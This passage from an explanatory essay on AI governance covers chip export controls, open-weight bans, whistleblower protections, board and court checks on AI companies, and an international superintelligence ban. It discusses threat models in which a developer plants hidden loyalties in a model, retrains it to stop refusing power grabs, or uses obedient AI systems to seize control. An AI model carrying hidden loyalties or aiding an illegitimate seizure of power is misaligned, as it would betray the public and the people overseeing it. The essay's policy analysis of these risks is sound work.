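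This record suggests that lying about chips is possible but hard on a large scale without somebody noticing. The bigger weakness was political, since the government itself approved the sales. Export controls also exclude developers by country, which is a very poor guide to their intentions, so a malicious billionaire in Texas can buy chips that a kind researcher in Shanghai can't.

#### Restricting open-weight models

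A malicious developer who can't train a model may be able to download one, so some people want governments to ban the release of the most dangerous open-weight models. None of the three state laws does this. A ban would be easy to enforce against a company that publishes a model under its own name, because everyone can see the release and enforcement wouldn't depend on the company's honesty.

Rules on who may build advanced AI would have to cover several countries. Rescorla (2026) reports in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the best open-weight models in July 2026 were Chinese. He thinks stopping sophisticated people from misusing AI is impractical because open models are already powerful enough for many harmful purposes, and he recommends dealing with the effects of misuse instead. His argument is convincing for abilities that are already public, but a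 delay could still give defenders time to prepare for a new and much more dangerous one.

### Checks inside the company

In the false-report example, only an employee could have spoken up before the release. The Illinois act forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling officials about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give those who do monthly updates. Directors normally see the reports each quarter, but the company doesn't have to share a report with a director accused in it, which is a sensible precaution against a bad boss.

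The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer asked to give a model a hidden loyalty might not qualify. Because of how the act defines catastrophic risk, the engineer might not be able to identify a breach of it either, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. None of these protections helps after AI systems have replaced the engineers.

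Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to prevent any one person from giving such an order successfully. They recommend security that holds even against senior executives, audits of the code and data used in training, and AI research systems that refuse to insert hidden loyalties. They also want companies to tell outsiders how they use their computers. A chief executive who needed five independent people to approve each change to a model would have to corrupt or replace all five.

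#### When a board says no

Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they may not be able to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Lau and colleagues report a similar case at Nvidia, where the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board prepared to remove him, following reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Trump and his vice president then pressed the directors, who reinstated Huang by 23 November.

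A board's legal power is evidently much weaker when the staff, the investors or the president would rather keep the person it has dismissed. A self-serving developer would probably try to win the support of at least one of them. Neither case shows that the chief executive was malicious, though, and the directors may have been wrong to want either man gone.

#### Can anyone enforce a mission?

OpenAI was founded as a charity to benefit humanity and later created a business to pay for its research. In 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). This arrangement came out of months of difficult talks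 with California's attorney general. In principle, the foundation can replace directors who betray the mission. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so this power checks the business mainly if they are willing to overrule their own decisions.

Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity". According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue for breach of charitable trust. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed his claims as "untimely", as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports.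 Musk announced an appeal.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise to benefit humanity, but the case shows how hard it is for an outsider to enforce a company's mission. That mission can change through many small decisions over several years, so an outsider may have too little evidence to sue early and be too late after waiting for proof. Musk also owned a competitor, which let OpenAI present the lawsuit as sabotage. An attorney general doesn't have that conflict of interest and is a more promising enforcer, if independent of the company and its political allies.

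#### Telling the model to refuse

A developer can also train its model to refuse some of the developer's own requests. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If this works, it restores some of the protection that soldiers give a democracy when they refuse unlawful orders.

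The obvious objection is that whoever controls the training can train the model to stop refusing. The experiments with open-weight models suggest this would be cheap. The head of a company could also keep a version that never learned to refuse, while the public used one that did.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they think the safeguards would still reduce the risk. A leader can't remove government oversight on his own. Other protections become harder to remove once people are used to them and understand their purpose. A leader may also never seriously consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears. The refusal is most useful for removing such easy opportunities. It can stop an impulsive order, and a chief executive who wants it gone has to ask somebody to remove it, which creates a witness. It is much less useful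 against a patient plotter whose only witnesses are AI systems that obey him.

### An international ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would stop everybody from building superintelligence for the time being. The United States and China would lead it, and nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable with the same computing power, because a limit on calculations becomes less useful as each calculation achieves more.

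Chip inspection depends less on the developer's honesty than the other rules do. Inspectors would count chips and monitor their use in the same way for every developer, so they wouldn't need to judge anyone's intentions or search a finished model for hidden loyalties.

The ban would shift the danger to governments. A state that signed and cheated would have ministries to help it hide chips, and it might soon have the only superintelligence project in the world. The smuggling allegations against Megaspeed suggest that even a rich country determined to track its chips can lose sight of some. Researchers can also work out better methods on paper, so enforcing a ban on that research would require intrusive surveillance of scientists. Supporters can fairly reply that a cheating state would have to work slowly and in secret, with fewer chips than it could use openly today, which would give others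 more time to react.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, even an imperfect ban is better than any system for choosing who builds one. If some developers could control one, a ban also delays great benefits, and the rules have to set how many developers may build one.

### Fewer builders or more?

Any rule that stops some people from building advanced AI gives more power to those it still allows to build it. Publishing the models spreads that power so that no single company can dominate, but it also means any malicious person can get a copy.

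In a hypothetical example, 1% of developers are bad, and all developers have equally good AI in equal amounts. One world allows three developers and another allows 300.

| | 3 developers | 300 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is bad | 3% | 95% |
| Share of the world's AI that each one controls | 33% | 0.3% |
| Average share in bad hands | 1% | 1% |

The average share of AI in bad hands is the same in both worlds, so which world is better depends on the kind of harm. If one copy is enough to design a weapon that kills millions, the chance that a bad developer has one is 3% with three developers and 95% with 300. Seizing a country is different because others can resist. If it takes a third of the world's AI, one bad developer out of three could do it. With 300 developers, about 100 would have to be bad and cooperate, which is practically impossible unless something corrupts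 them all at once.

The best argument for restriction is that an advanced model could be used as a weapon, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Three companies are also much easier to inspect than 300. Regulators could examine their managers, count their chips and put evaluators in their offices. If careful vetting reduced the share of bad developers to 0.3%, the chance that at least one of the three was bad would fall to about 1%.

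The best argument for spreading access starts with the risk of a coup. Vetting may not reduce the share of bad developers, because people who badly want power will compete hardest for the few licences, and those who succeed may change once they have power. The officials who issue the licences could favour companies that obey the president. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts. Licensing only a few companies would also leave everybody else dependent on them. Rescorla points out that anyone who uses a company's hosted model has to trust the company to protect their private data and give truthful answers. A model that people run on their own computers is somewhat safer, though it may still behave maliciously if an untrustworthy developer trained it. He wants trusted developers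 to offer both kinds.

Each side is right about a different danger, so a government could in principle restrict the abilities that could cause a catastrophe if even one copy of a model were misused, and let the rest spread widely. A company might remove detailed knowledge of dangerous biology from a model before publishing it, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and keep the complete version secure. This is harder for general skills, because the same planning ability that helps a small business could help a terrorist organise an attack or a president organise a coup, and nobody knows how to remove only the harmful uses.

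Davidson and colleagues suggest letting several independent groups use the strongest models while the model files stay on guarded computers. These groups, which might include rival companies, legislators and courts, would have access to the same abilities as the head of the laboratory. That would make a secret advantage harder to build up without making copies of the models available to terrorists. The serious weakness is that whoever runs the computers can cut off everyone else's access during a coup.
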